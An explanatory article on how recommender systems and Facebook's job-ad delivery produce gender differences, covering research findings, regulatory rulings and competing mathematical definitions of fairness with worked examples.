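# Group differences in recommendations: which are legitimate and which reinforce harmful stereotypes

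## How a recommender comes to show different groups different things

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large catalogue to show each person. Film services, shops, news sites, job boards and advertising networks all use one. Because the choices are personal, two people seldom get the same list, and groups can get different lists on average. Women and men, or members of different ethnic groups, may see different films, jobs, courses, news and products. A *group difference* is any such difference between groups, whether or not it is fair. Some group differences reflect what people want, some reflect a *stereotype*, and many reflect both. A stereotype is a widely held association between a group and a trait, role or taste, whether or not it is accurate on average.

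*Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) compared the ten films that each of four algorithms ranked highest for women and for men, using research data rather than a live service. All four gave women more romances and men more action films. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness placed real job adverts on Facebook in the UK without targeting by gender, and let the platform's delivery system choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses.

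In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm for showing job adverts reinforced gender stereotypes (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, the French rights watchdog called the system indirect discrimination, which roughly means a neutral-looking practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejects the French ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

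In both cases, software estimated what each person would respond to, and the estimates tracked gender. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that its system tries to show people the "ads they will be most interested in", a defence that would apply equally to the film recommendations. It is also unclear whether accuracy distinguishes the two cases. In the film data, precision (the share of the ten recommended films that the person had chosen, according to records the researchers held back) was about the same for women and men. A prediction that men are more likely to click on an advert for mechanics may also be right.

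### How the list comes about

There are two basic ways to predict what somebody will like. Content-based matching, in the description that *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, gives, suggests items similar to those the person liked before and takes no account of anyone else's opinion. The software keeps a profile of the user and a description of each item, and scores how well they fit. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (2024) puts the predicted score of item $i$ for user $u$ as

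$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \theta(u)^{\top}\phi(i)$$

where $\theta(u)$ is the user's profile and $\phi(i)$ the item's features, both written as lists of numbers. Multiply the lists entry by entry and add up. Suppose a profile has 0.7 for romance and 0.3 for action. A film with 0.8 romance and 0.2 action scores 0.62, and a film with 0.1 romance and 0.9 action scores 0.34, so the romance goes higher on the page.

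Collaborative filtering works from other people's behaviour instead. If you and a stranger rated thirty films alike, another film the stranger liked is a decent guess for you. A common version, matrix factorisation, uses no hand-written features. It gives every user and item a short list of initially meaningless numbers, then adjusts them until multiplying a user's list by an item's gives a high result if the user watched, bought or clicked on the item, and a low result otherwise. Engineers don't specify what any of the numbers stand for.

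The target of this adjusting matters more than the method. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes the usual setup for a job platform, in which an offer counts as relevant if the user interacted with it, for instance by clicking or applying, and as irrelevant otherwise. A good ranking then puts the relevant offers near the top, where people look. This measure does not include pay, the person's chances of getting the job, or what the person might have wanted had they known about it. The platform also has its own interests. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) distinguishes the people who receive recommendations from the providers of the items and from the platform, which usually takes a share of any sale it brings about.

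### What users choose, and what the software makes of it

The simplest reason a recommender shows groups different things is that the groups behave differently. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) covers 1,259 users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each user had at least 90 ratings of action films and romances. The men's ratings leaned strongly towards action and the women's moderately towards romance. A recommender that follows users' tastes will give these two groups different lists, and it would work badly if it didn't.

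In the 2018 experiment, an algorithm that recommends whatever similar users liked pushed the men's lists further towards action than their ratings warranted. It pushed the women's lists towards action as well, so a woman who liked romances could fairly have complained that she got too few of them. Men outnumbered women in the sample by more than three to one, but that wasn't the only reason, since a sample with equal numbers gave much the same result. *Crank up the volume* (2019) repeated the exercise with more algorithms and found that their effects differed. Matching by similar users exaggerated men's leanings more than women's, while matching by similar items affected women more. Whether recommendations only reflect what users want therefore depends on the algorithm and has to be checked for each one.

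### Gender without a gender label

A system may also use the group label directly, even if the label is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Scientific American lists age, gender and location among the customer data that some recommendation algorithms use. Netflix, however, tells its members that its system does not use demographic information such as age or gender.

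The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) reports that the field widely dismisses leaving out a protected attribute as a solution, because other data carry the same information. Past clicks, a job title or a shopping basket can each serve as a *proxy*, information from which the attribute can be inferred.

A recommender can pick up users' gender from their behavior even when gender is not among its inputs. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a production-grade Spotify podcast model twice, once with users' gender and once without. They then tried to predict the gender of 19,000 users, half of them women, from the lists of numbers the model had assigned to them. A simple classifier was right 99% of the time when the model had been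 trained with gender and about 82% of the time when it had not, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing gender weakened the model's association of sports podcasts with men by 22% and of true crime with women by about 19%, leaving most of both in place. Three podcasts from a person's listening history were enough to predict gender with 83% accuracy, whether or not the model had been trained with gender. Other services may show less of this, because podcast listening is unusually gendered and the researchers measured an early stage of the system, not the final lists that listeners saw.

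Outsiders can also infer users' gender. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites work that did so from ratings after only a small number of users had disclosed their gender. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, used the recommendations themselves and reached 76% accuracy for films and 65% for music. The film figure is weaker than it looks because most MovieLens users are men, so guessing "man" every time would also score well. The F1 score, which weighs false alarms against misses and corrects for some of this imbalance, was about 0.67 out of 1.

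In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) examined how a recommender picks up gender when nobody enters it. They trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon Fashion data. After pruning, the data covered about 1.1 million shoppers and 182,000 products, but they used only 40% of the shoppers to save computing time. Any rating, good or bad, counted as an interaction. The model received no product categories and no information about the shoppers, and it represented each product as 20 numbers.

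A person can't interpret those 20 numbers, because each one mixes many ideas. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe every product using 50 units, only a few of which are active at a time. They hoped that individual units would correspond to single ideas. In the variant they chose, the first five units must give a usable description on their own, the first ten a better one, and so on, which pushes broad themes into the early units and finer ones into the later units. This network was also trained without category labels. After training, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, named each unit's theme based on the 25 products that activated it most. Six of the 50 units responded to women's clothing, dresses, lingerie and shoes.

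People who buy one dress tend to buy other women's items and few men's ties, so a model predicts purchases better if it places women's products near one another. It can learn this grouping from the purchases alone, without gender labels.

Alfasi and colleagues then changed the activity of the six units for 50 randomly chosen shoppers. Women's products initially made up 53% of the top-50 lists. Multiplying the units' activity by 1.5 raised that share to 54%, and halving the activity lowered it to 52%. About 97% of the recommended items stayed the same. Reducing the activity made bras, lingerie and flats less common, and jeans and athletic wear more common.

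That is a small effect, one slot in a hundred, measured on 50 people. It is in the expected direction, and the units do seem to influence the lists somewhat, but other parts of the model evidently produce most of the gendered pattern. The dataset also covers an especially gendered kind of shopping, and an AI system supplied the labels. More importantly, the researchers had no data on the shoppers' gender. The units they found respond to women's products, whoever is shopping, so a man buying his wife a dress activates them too. The model can therefore sort shoppers largely by gender without any belief about what women are like.

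### Employers, advertisers and the next round of training

Some group differences come from the advertiser rather than the user or the model. Besides its delivery test, Global Witness submitted job adverts with settings that excluded either women or people over 55. Facebook approved the adverts after asking Global Witness to confirm that it complied with the non-discrimination policy, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. By then, following lawsuits by civil rights organisations, Facebook had stopped advertisers in the United States, and later Canada, from targeting job, housing and credit offers by age or gender. When an employer chooses whom to exclude and the platform allows it, changing the prediction model would not change the outcome.

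Third parties, such as podcast producers, also decide what there is to recommend. Beattie and colleagues cite an industry report in which women said they would listen to more podcasts if more of them had female hosts. If they would, part of what looks like women's taste in the listening data is a response to what producers chose to make.

In a *feedback loop*, recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. Kheya and colleagues give the example of a man who watches mostly action and science fiction, with the occasional romance. The romances slip down his list, he watches fewer of them, and eventually he might stop getting any, although he enjoys them. Matrix factorisation could make this worse. In the Amazon Fashion model, products a shopper had not interacted with could serve as negative examples in training, and the records did not distinguish products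 the shopper had passed over from those the shopper had never seen. The evidence is mixed on how far real systems drift in this way.

### Harm, and why the source does not settle the question

Writers on fairness distinguish two kinds of harm. *Allocative harm* is the loss of an opportunity or resource, such as never seeing a job advert. *Representational harm* comes from how a group is portrayed or classed, whether or not anyone loses an opportunity. A page that shows every woman nursery work and every man work with engines may cause representational harm even to people who are not looking for a job.

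The first kind of harm differs most clearly between the films and the mechanics. A woman who isn't shown a job advert may lose a wage, whereas one who isn't shown an action film loses an evening's entertainment at most. Netflix points out that its members can always search the entire catalogue. A woman looking for work can search a job board, but she is less likely to find a vacancy she hasn't heard of. Representational harm is harder to attribute to only one of the two cases. For podcasts, Beattie and colleagues say the harm arises when a model drives users towards gendered habits "they might otherwise not partake in". They concede that some would call the same recommendations useful, and they leave open at what level the reinforcement becomes harmful.

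An operator needs to know the source of a difference to judge which remedy might work. Deleting a gender field does little about proxies for gender, and rules on advertisers' targeting do nothing about differences that come from users' clicks. The source also affects who should answer for the result. But it doesn't settle whether the difference is legitimate, which can't be assumed just because the difference comes from users, or ruled out just because it comes from a label or an employer.

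Whether a recommender uses a group label or follows users' behaviour doesn't determine whether the differences it produces are legitimate. A clothes shop that asks new customers whether they want the women's or the men's department is using something very close to a gender label, and hardly anyone minds. Burke describes the opposite case, in which men click more optimistically than women on highly paid jobs. A recommender will then learn to show men better-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified women, even if it has no gender field and no employer prefers either gender. Every step follows the users' own behaviour, but many people would still object to the result.

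Burke does not conclude that recommenders should override preferences. Some people would rather have flexible hours or a short commute than a higher salary, and a system that ignored this would serve them badly. But an operator who wants women and men with similar qualifications to see similar salaries has to specify salary as the outcome that matters and adjust the ranking for it, which will sometimes put a better-paid job above the one the user would have picked.

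## Film recommendations and the competing definitions of fairness

The four film algorithms that Kheya and colleagues compared treated women and men alike when judged by precision, but not when judged by genre. Researchers haven't agreed on which standard to use. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, finds no universal definition of fairness even for recommenders alone, and adds that researchers often adopt a measure without studying its limits.

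A made-up example shows where the definitions disagree. Suppose each man likes six action films and four romances, and each woman likes four action films and six romances. The catalogue has many more of both genres. Everyone gets a list of ten films. The operator decides how many places each genre gets, and the software fills those places with films the person likes before adding others.

The operator could choose mirrored lists, which follow taste, with six action films and four romances for men and the reverse for women. Exaggerated lists would have eight action films and two romances for men, and the reverse for women. Identical lists would have five of each for everybody. A man likes all ten films on a mirrored list, nine on an identical list, and eight on an exaggerated list (six of the eight action films and both romances). The totals for women are the same.

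### Equal accuracy

*Equal accuracy* is the requirement that recommendations match users' tastes equally well in each group. If $L_u$ is the list that user $u$ gets and $T_u$ is the set of films $u$ likes, precision is

$$\text{Prec}(u) = \frac{|L_u \cap T_u|}{|L_u|}$$

and equal accuracy holds when the average over women equals the average over men. Precision is 1.0 for mirrored lists, 0.8 for exaggerated ones and 0.9 for identical ones, the same for both groups each time, so all three pass. An operator who checked nothing else would have no reason to look into the exaggerated lists, although they serve everyone worst.

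A close relative, equal opportunity, comes from research on yes-or-no decisions. It compares how much of what people like reaches them:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, s=\text{man})$$

Here $y=1$ means that the person likes the film, $\hat{y}=1$ that the system recommends it, and $s$ is the person's gender. This doesn't distinguish the three policies either, because everyone in the example likes ten films and is recommended ten, so the figures are the same as for precision. A stricter version, equalised odds, also compares mistaken recommendations. Vassøy and Langseth point out that the importance of such mistakes depends on the setting. A loan applicant is glad to get a loan the bank should have refused, but a viewer gains nothing from a film they don't like.

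Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, work with predicted ratings instead of lists, which lets them look at the direction of the errors. For film $j$, let $e_w(j)$ be the average predicted rating minus the average real rating among women, and $e_m(j)$ the same for men. Over $n$ films, they define value unfairness and absolute unfairness as

$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\left|e_w(j) - e_m(j)\right| \qquad U_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\Big|\,|e_w(j)| - |e_m(j)|\,\Big|$$

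Suppose the predictions run half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men. The errors are equally large, so absolute unfairness is zero, but value unfairness is 1. Two further measures separate the directions:

$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\left|\max\{0,-e_w(j)\} - \max\{0,-e_m(j)\}\right|$$

counts only predictions that are too low, and overestimation unfairness, with the minus signs inside the brackets removed, counts only those that are too high. Underestimation matters more where a missed recommendation is costly, as when a gifted student never hears of a subject she would excel in. Overestimation matters more where people must spend a lot of time evaluating each suggestion.

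All four measures can hide errors because they average within each group before comparing the groups. If a film's predicted rating is a point too high for half the women and a point too low for the other half, the errors cancel and $e_w(j)$ is zero.

Yao and Huang also added these measures to the training objective as penalties. In a simulation of 400 students and 300 courses, where few women enjoyed science and rating rates were uneven, the penalty on value unfairness reduced that measure from 0.65 to 0.25 and cut average prediction error by more than half. With real ratings from 2,953 MovieLens users, the same penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223 and left the error about the same. The simulated students came in four sharply different types, which probably made them easier to correct for than real viewers.

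### Statistical parity, genre by genre

*Statistical parity* is the requirement that groups receive the same distribution of recommendations. For a single yes-or-no recommendation it says

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=\text{man})$$

This definition differs from equal opportunity only in that it omits $y$, what the person likes. Of the three policies, only the identical lists satisfy it.

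Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, state the requirement more generally as $\hat{y} \perp s$. The outcome and the protected attribute must be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Their earlier algorithms equalised only the groups' average predicted ratings, which isn't enough. If a film has a predicted rating of 3 for every woman, 1 for half the men and 5 for the other half, the averages agree, but a 5 still identifies a man. The newer algorithms therefore equalise the spread of the ratings too. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) compares this requirement with a weaker one, independence among people who are alike on other features. The weaker requirement still allows gender to influence recommendations through those features. The difference that remains between groups when people are matched on those features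 is the *conditional gap*, which is more useful for jobs than for films.

Kheya and colleagues adapted statistical parity to genres. Their category coverage is the average share of the list that a genre takes up, with a film that belongs to two genres counting half towards each. For genre $c$ and a group of users $U$,

$$CC(c, U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\frac{1}{|L_u|}\sum_{v \in L_u}\frac{C_{v,c}}{|C_v|}$$

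where $C_{v,c}$ is 1 if film $v$ belongs to the genre and 0 if not, and $|C_v|$ is the number of genres the film has. The gap between women and men, summed over all genres, is

$$\text{Gap} = \sum_{c}\left|CC(c, U_{\text{men}}) - CC(c, U_{\text{women}})\right|$$

In the example, identical lists score 0, mirrored lists score 0.4 and exaggerated lists score 1.2. Kheya and colleagues also computed five variants, most of which give more weight to films near the top of the list.

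To shrink the gap, they used it as a regularisation term, a penalty that training tries to keep low along with the ordinary prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the gap counts. The researchers chose values between 0.2 and 0.6, each of which reduced the gap without losing what they considered too much accuracy.

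They tried this with 50-item lists on three datasets. MovieLens 100K has 943 users and about 99,000 interactions, MovieLens 1M has 6,040 users and about a million interactions, and a set of Yelp reviews of restaurants and other local businesses has 1,316 users and about 98,000 interactions. Besides matrix factorisation, they used NeuMF, which extends it with a neural network, and VAE-CF, which compresses each user's history and reconstructs it. The table shows the gap before and after the penalty and, in brackets, the relative change in NDCG, an accuracy score that gives more credit for relevant items near the top.

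| Model | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.029 → 0.023 (−9%) | 0.178 → 0.116 (−24%) | 0.036 → 0.016 (−36%) |
| NeuMF | 0.172 → 0.033 (−4%) | 0.310 → 0.150 (+2%) | 0.059 → 0.031 (−37%) |
| VAE-CF | 0.019 → 0.014 (−4%) | 0.255 → 0.223 (−3%) | 0.005 → 0.002 (−2%) |

The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the model and the data. NeuMF's gap shrank by four-fifths on the smaller film dataset with almost no loss of accuracy, and on the larger one the model became slightly more accurate, perhaps because the penalty stopped it from fitting noise. Kheya and colleagues describe the overall loss as not substantial, which is hard to reconcile with the drops of more than a third on Yelp. NDCG here measures agreement with choices people had already made, so a drop doesn't show directly that viewers would be less satisfied.

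A gap of zero is less clearly the right target. Kheya and colleagues read any gap well above zero as discriminatory, but their formula, like statistical parity itself, doesn't account for what women and men like. The mirrored lists in the example have a gap of 0.4 because the tastes differ by exactly that much. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that personalisation should include gender-specific preferences, balanced against the risk of reinforcing stereotypes. They also recommend a heavier penalty for jobs and housing than for films.

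### Calibration to each user's tastes

A different target is the user's own history. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, starts from someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and proposes that about 70% of the recommendations should be romances and 30% action. Steck, who worked at Netflix, calls such a list calibrated. Let $p(g \mid u)$ be genre $g$'s share of what user $u$ has watched and $q(g \mid u)$ its share of the list. The miscalibration of the list is

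$$C(p, q) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid u)\,\log\frac{p(g \mid u)}{q(g \mid u)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the shares match, and it penalises a list heavily for leaving out a genre the user watches only now and then. (If a genre is missing altogether the formula gives infinity, so in practice Steck mixes 1% of $p$ into $q$.)

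The three policies come out as follows.

| Lists | Precision, women and men | Genre gap | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Identical | 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 |

Only the mirrored lists are calibrated, but the identical lists come much closer to calibration than the exaggerated ones. An operator who replaced exaggerated lists with identical ones would therefore improve both parity and the match to users' tastes. Choosing between mirrored and identical lists is harder, because no policy can satisfy both calibration and statistical parity when the groups' tastes differ on average. A comparable impossibility theorem holds for yes-or-no predictions, and *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) concludes from it that one has to pick a criterion or find a trade-off.

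Exaggerated lists reduce accuracy in the example because the software has complete information about which films each person likes. Steck shows that they can increase accuracy when the software lacks that information. If it has only the fact that a user picks romances 70% of the time, a list of nothing but romances should be right 70% of the time, while a list whose genres are drawn at random in the proportions 70 to 30 should be right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time.

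Accounting for films' popularity needn't change this. In a large MovieLens dataset, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. Steck's user prefers romance to action by a factor of $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$. The user is therefore more likely to watch the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film, so the most accurate list of ten has no action films. This can happen even when the data are free of bias.

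Steck's remedy is to rearrange the finished recommendations. The software looks for the list $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,s(I) - \lambda\,C(p, q(I))$$

where $s(I)$ is the sum of the films' predicted scores and $\lambda$ is the weight on calibration. It builds the list one film at a time, adding whichever film improves this total most. Gender appears nowhere in the calculation.

*Bias disparity*, which the earlier experiments on action films and romances used, is a group version of the same idea. Mansoury and Burke (2019), in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, describe it as the degree to which recommendations fail to reflect a group's preferences across categories. If $PR_S(G, c)$ is the share of category $c$ among the items that group $G$ liked, and $PR_R(G, c)$ its share among the items recommended to the group, then

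$$BD(G, c) = \frac{PR_R(G, c) - PR_S(G, c)}{PR_S(G, c)}$$

A positive value means that the algorithm amplified the preference, and a negative value means that it dampened the preference. For men, bias disparity is +33% for action and −50% for romance with exaggerated lists, compared with −17% and +25% with identical lists. Because the measure uses group totals, it can hide poor calibration for individuals. If half the women watched only romances and the other half only action films, and each woman got five films of each genre, bias disparity would be zero even though none of their lists would be calibrated.

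### One man with different tastes

One man might like four action films and six romances, as the women do. If the operator sets the genre mix by gender and uses the exaggerated lists, this man gets eight action films and two romances. He likes four of the action films and both romances, which makes six hits, while the women's mix would give him eight. His worse list barely affects a comparison of accuracy between the groups, because with 100 men in the group, their average precision falls only from 0.8 to 0.798.

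*Envy-freeness*, the requirement that nobody would prefer another person's recommendations to their own, does detect it. Write $\pi(i)$ for what person $i$ receives and $\succeq_i$ for "person $i$ likes at least as much as". The condition is

$$\pi(i) \succeq_i \pi(j) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

All three policies passed before this man arrived, because a typical viewer does at least as well with their own group's mix as with the other's. With him in the group, the exaggerated lists fail. Mirrored lists also fail if the operator mirrors the tastes of the average man, because this man would like eight films from the men's mix and ten from the women's. If the operator instead calibrates the mirrored lists to each person, they pass, because he gets the same mix as the women and likes everything on it. Identical lists pass because nobody has a different mix to envy. More generally, *The AR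 Fairness Metamodel* (2026) proves that its version of group fairness rules out envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute.

His case also bears on *counterfactual fairness*, the requirement that a person's recommendations would be the same had their protected attribute been different. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) puts it as

$$P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x, do(z'))$$

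where $y$ is the outcome for the user, $x$ stands for the user's other features, $z$ for the protected attribute as it is, and $do(z')$ for setting that attribute to another value by intervention. A system that assigns genre mixes by gender fails, since he would get a different list as a woman.

Whether a recommender based on viewing history passes a counterfactual fairness test depends on what else is assumed to change with the user's gender. If only the gender field changes and the history stays the same, a recommender without that field passes automatically, even if the history contains many proxies for gender. If being a woman would have led someone to watch different films, even perfectly calibrated lists could fail. Some methods therefore divide gender's influence into fair and unfair paths and remove only the unfair ones, but someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

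*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) is stricter and limits how much the system's internal description of a user depends on the protected attribute. It uses an adversary, a second model trained to predict the attribute while the recommender is trained to prevent this. Kheya and colleagues compared a counterfactual model trained with an adversary to plain matrix factorisation. The counterfactual model had a larger genre gap on all three datasets, for instance 0.26 against 0.18 on MovieLens 1M. The researchers suspect that long training made the model overfit on Yelp. Whatever the cause, a designer who aims for counterfactual fairness can't assume that statistical parity will follow.

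### When people may differ because they want to

Envy-freeness is easy to satisfy with films, because recommending a film to one person takes nothing from anyone else. It is harder to satisfy when places are limited. Kim, Korolova and colleagues imagine a university that assigns final-year students to interviews with software companies (*Preference-Informed Fairness*, 2019). A student with poor grades may well envy a student with excellent grades who gets an interview at the company they both prefer, but few people would call the assignment unfair.

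The usual alternative is individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar outcomes:

$$D(\pi(i), \pi(j)) \leq d(i, j)$$

Here $d$ measures how different two people are, in qualifications for example, and $D$ measures how different their outcomes are. Individual fairness has the opposite problem. Suppose three equally qualified students each prefer a different company, perhaps because of its location or hours. Individual fairness requires that all three have nearly the same chance at each company, so they can't each be given their favourite.

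Kim and colleagues combine the two. Their *preference-informed individual fairness* holds if, for every pair $i$ and $j$, there is some alternative outcome $p$ such that

$$D(p, \pi(j)) \leq d(i, j) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(i) \succeq_i p$$

Person $i$ may receive something different from a similar person $j$, provided that $i$ likes it at least as much as some outcome that would have counted as similar treatment. For two people who are exactly alike in the relevant respects, *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021) reduces this to requiring that they either get the same thing or each prefer their own outcome to the other's. The three students can all have their favourites, and the weak student's envy no longer counts against the university.

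The gain from taking preferences into account can be large. Suppose there are $n$ companies and a group of equally qualified students. Each student cares about only one company, and each company is the favourite of an equal share of the students. Under individual fairness, students can at best all enter the same lottery, which gives each of them their favourite with probability $1/n$. The preference-informed version lets every student have their first choice, so total satisfaction is $n$ times as high.

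Statistical parity also has a preference-informed version. A decision rule passes if there is an alternative that satisfies parity, changes nothing for people outside the protected group, and is no better for any member of the group than what they already have. Suppose women are the protected group for the film lists. The obvious alternative is to give them the men's mix. Under mirrored lists, that would cut women's hits from ten to eight, so the mirrored lists pass although they violate ordinary parity. The exaggerated lists also pass, because the men's mix would cut women's hits from eight to six. Women would be better off with mirrored lists than with either the exaggerated lists or the men's mix, but the test doesn't account for this because it compares their lists only with what parity would give them.

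Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If a platform profits from showing people recommendations they find useless, and each person would find everyone else's just as useless, nobody envies anybody and the definition is satisfied. They suggest adding a minimum level of satisfaction as a separate condition.

### Should film lists follow taste?

Yao and Huang argue that statistical parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the protected attribute, and that enforcing it in other cases may badly damage the recommendations. In the worked example, switching from mirrored to identical lists takes away one film each person likes, a romance for women and an action film for men, and replaces it with one they don't like.

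Parity also doesn't require the operator to split the genres evenly. Giving everybody the men's mix satisfies it just as well, and then men have ten hits and women eight. Kim and colleagues warn that under individual fairness, too, the operator may choose whatever the majority prefers, harming the people the rule was meant to protect. Yao and Huang's simulation is also some evidence against parity. A penalty on the difference in average predicted ratings reduced that difference from 0.36 to 0.25 but raised value unfairness from 0.65 to 0.70. The case for following each person's tastes is strong for films, where the stakes are low, because doing so avoids these problems and also serves the man who prefers romances.

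The main reply is that a calibrated list follows what someone has watched, which isn't the same as what they would enjoy. In the MovieLens data that Yao and Huang used, men had rated 83 action films each on average and women 52, which suggests that women care less for action. Yet women and men gave those films the same average rating, 3.45 out of 5. This doesn't prove that women in general like action as much as men do, since people mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, and the women who chose action films may have been the keenest. But if a woman has never been shown a good action film, the software has no record that she would have liked it, so it can't correct its recommendations. Yao and Huang describe the same problem with science courses, where women who rarely get recommendations for them also rarely rate them.

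Steck accepts part of this. Calibration helps to stop a feedback loop from narrowing what a person watches to their main interest, but it doesn't introduce new interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the work that followed, recalls a long-standing complaint that lists built for accuracy alone can also be boring. Steck's answer is to replace the target $p$ with a blend,

$$\bar{p}(g \mid u) = \beta\,p_0(g) + (1-\beta)\,p(g \mid u)$$

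where $p_0$ is a mix that gives every genre some place, such as the average over all users, and $\beta$ sets how much of it to include.

This also changes the difference between groups. Because $p_0$ is the same for everyone, it cancels when one subtracts the women's average from the men's, and what remains is $1-\beta$ times the original difference. With $\beta = 0.2$ and an even mix for $p_0$, the action share in the example goes from 60% to 58% for men and from 40% to 42% for women. With $\beta = 1$ everybody gets the same mix, which is statistical parity. So the dispute is partly about a quantity, and a modest $\beta$ costs viewers little. (Whether they would mind is something that experiments on de-biased career suggestions can help to answer.)

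The worry about narrowing supports some value above zero, but not full parity. It applies to anyone whose list is monotonous, and a man who is shown only war films has a narrower list than a woman whose list is 60% romance. Someone who wants women and men to be shown the same genres needs another reason, for instance that the pattern itself does harm by presenting romance as women's purpose.

Preference-based definitions of fairness are harder to defend outside film recommendations. Kim and colleagues assume that the system knows people's preferences, that the options are acceptable in themselves, and that differences matching people's preferences are fair. They concede that estimates of preferences may be worse for minorities, and that a society may want to treat people as equals even against their individual wishes. One of their examples, taken from earlier work on advertising, involves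 one campaign for a well-paid technology job and another for children's toys. Under individual fairness, a qualified parent who is interested in toys must see the job advert as often as an equally qualified person without children. Kim and colleagues consider this too restrictive, and their definition allows the platform to show the parent toys instead. But a parent can prefer to look at toys on a given evening without preferring toys to a better job, and a record of clicks shows only the first preference.

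## Job adverts on Facebook

An employer who buys a job advert on Facebook decides who may see it, and Facebook's software then picks the viewers from those people. Researchers call this second step *ad delivery* and a group difference that arises during it *skew*.

### From the employer's settings to the screen

The employer writes the advert, sets a budget, describes an audience (adults within 25 kilometres of Utrecht, for instance) and picks an objective. With the *reach* objective, Facebook tries to show the advert to as many people in the audience as possible. With the *conversion* objective, it looks for people who are likely to take an action such as clicking through to the employer's website or applying.

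Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, last updated in May 2026, requires anyone advertising jobs to people in the United States, Canada or Europe to include all genders and all ages from 18 up in their audience. The European rule took effect in December 2021, after Global Witness got Facebook to approve UK adverts that excluded women.

The rest happens in an auction, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Whenever there is room to show somebody an advert, all the adverts whose audience includes that person compete for the space. The one with the highest total value wins:

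$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Ad quality is a score for the text and image. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Facebook bid for each viewer, so Meta's software controls the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality score, and the advertiser sees none of them.

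An auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a very large difference in who sees a job advert. Suppose an employer bids one dollar per click to advertise a mechanic's job, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women would click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 2 cents for a male viewer and 1.5 cents for a female viewer. If the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for everybody, the mechanic's job wins every auction for a man but is never shown to a woman, even though women would have supplied three clicks for every four from the same number of men. In practice, the split is rarely this complete, because predictions vary from person to person and the rival adverts change.

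Skew can also arise when women and men are equally interested. Say 2% of women would click too, but shops competing for female customers have raised the best rival advert for women to 2.5 cents. Again only men see the job advert, this time because they are cheaper to reach.

### The Global Witness tests

In its 2021 UK test, Global Witness advertised for pilots and psychologists as well as mechanics and nursery nurses. Men made up 75% of the people who saw the pilot advert, and women made up 77% of those who saw the psychologist advert. If equal numbers of women and men had been available to see the adverts, a man would have been 24 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advert and three times as likely to see the pilot advert. Men outnumbered women on Facebook, but women were over 40% of users, so the make-up of the site explains little of these gaps.

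In 2022 and 2023 Global Witness ran further tests abroad. A CNN report carried by KVIA lists the countries as the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in an interview for Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, paid Facebook to show them, and checked the results about a week later. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men received 90.9% of the views of adverts for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of the views for stereotypically female ones such as preschool teacher.

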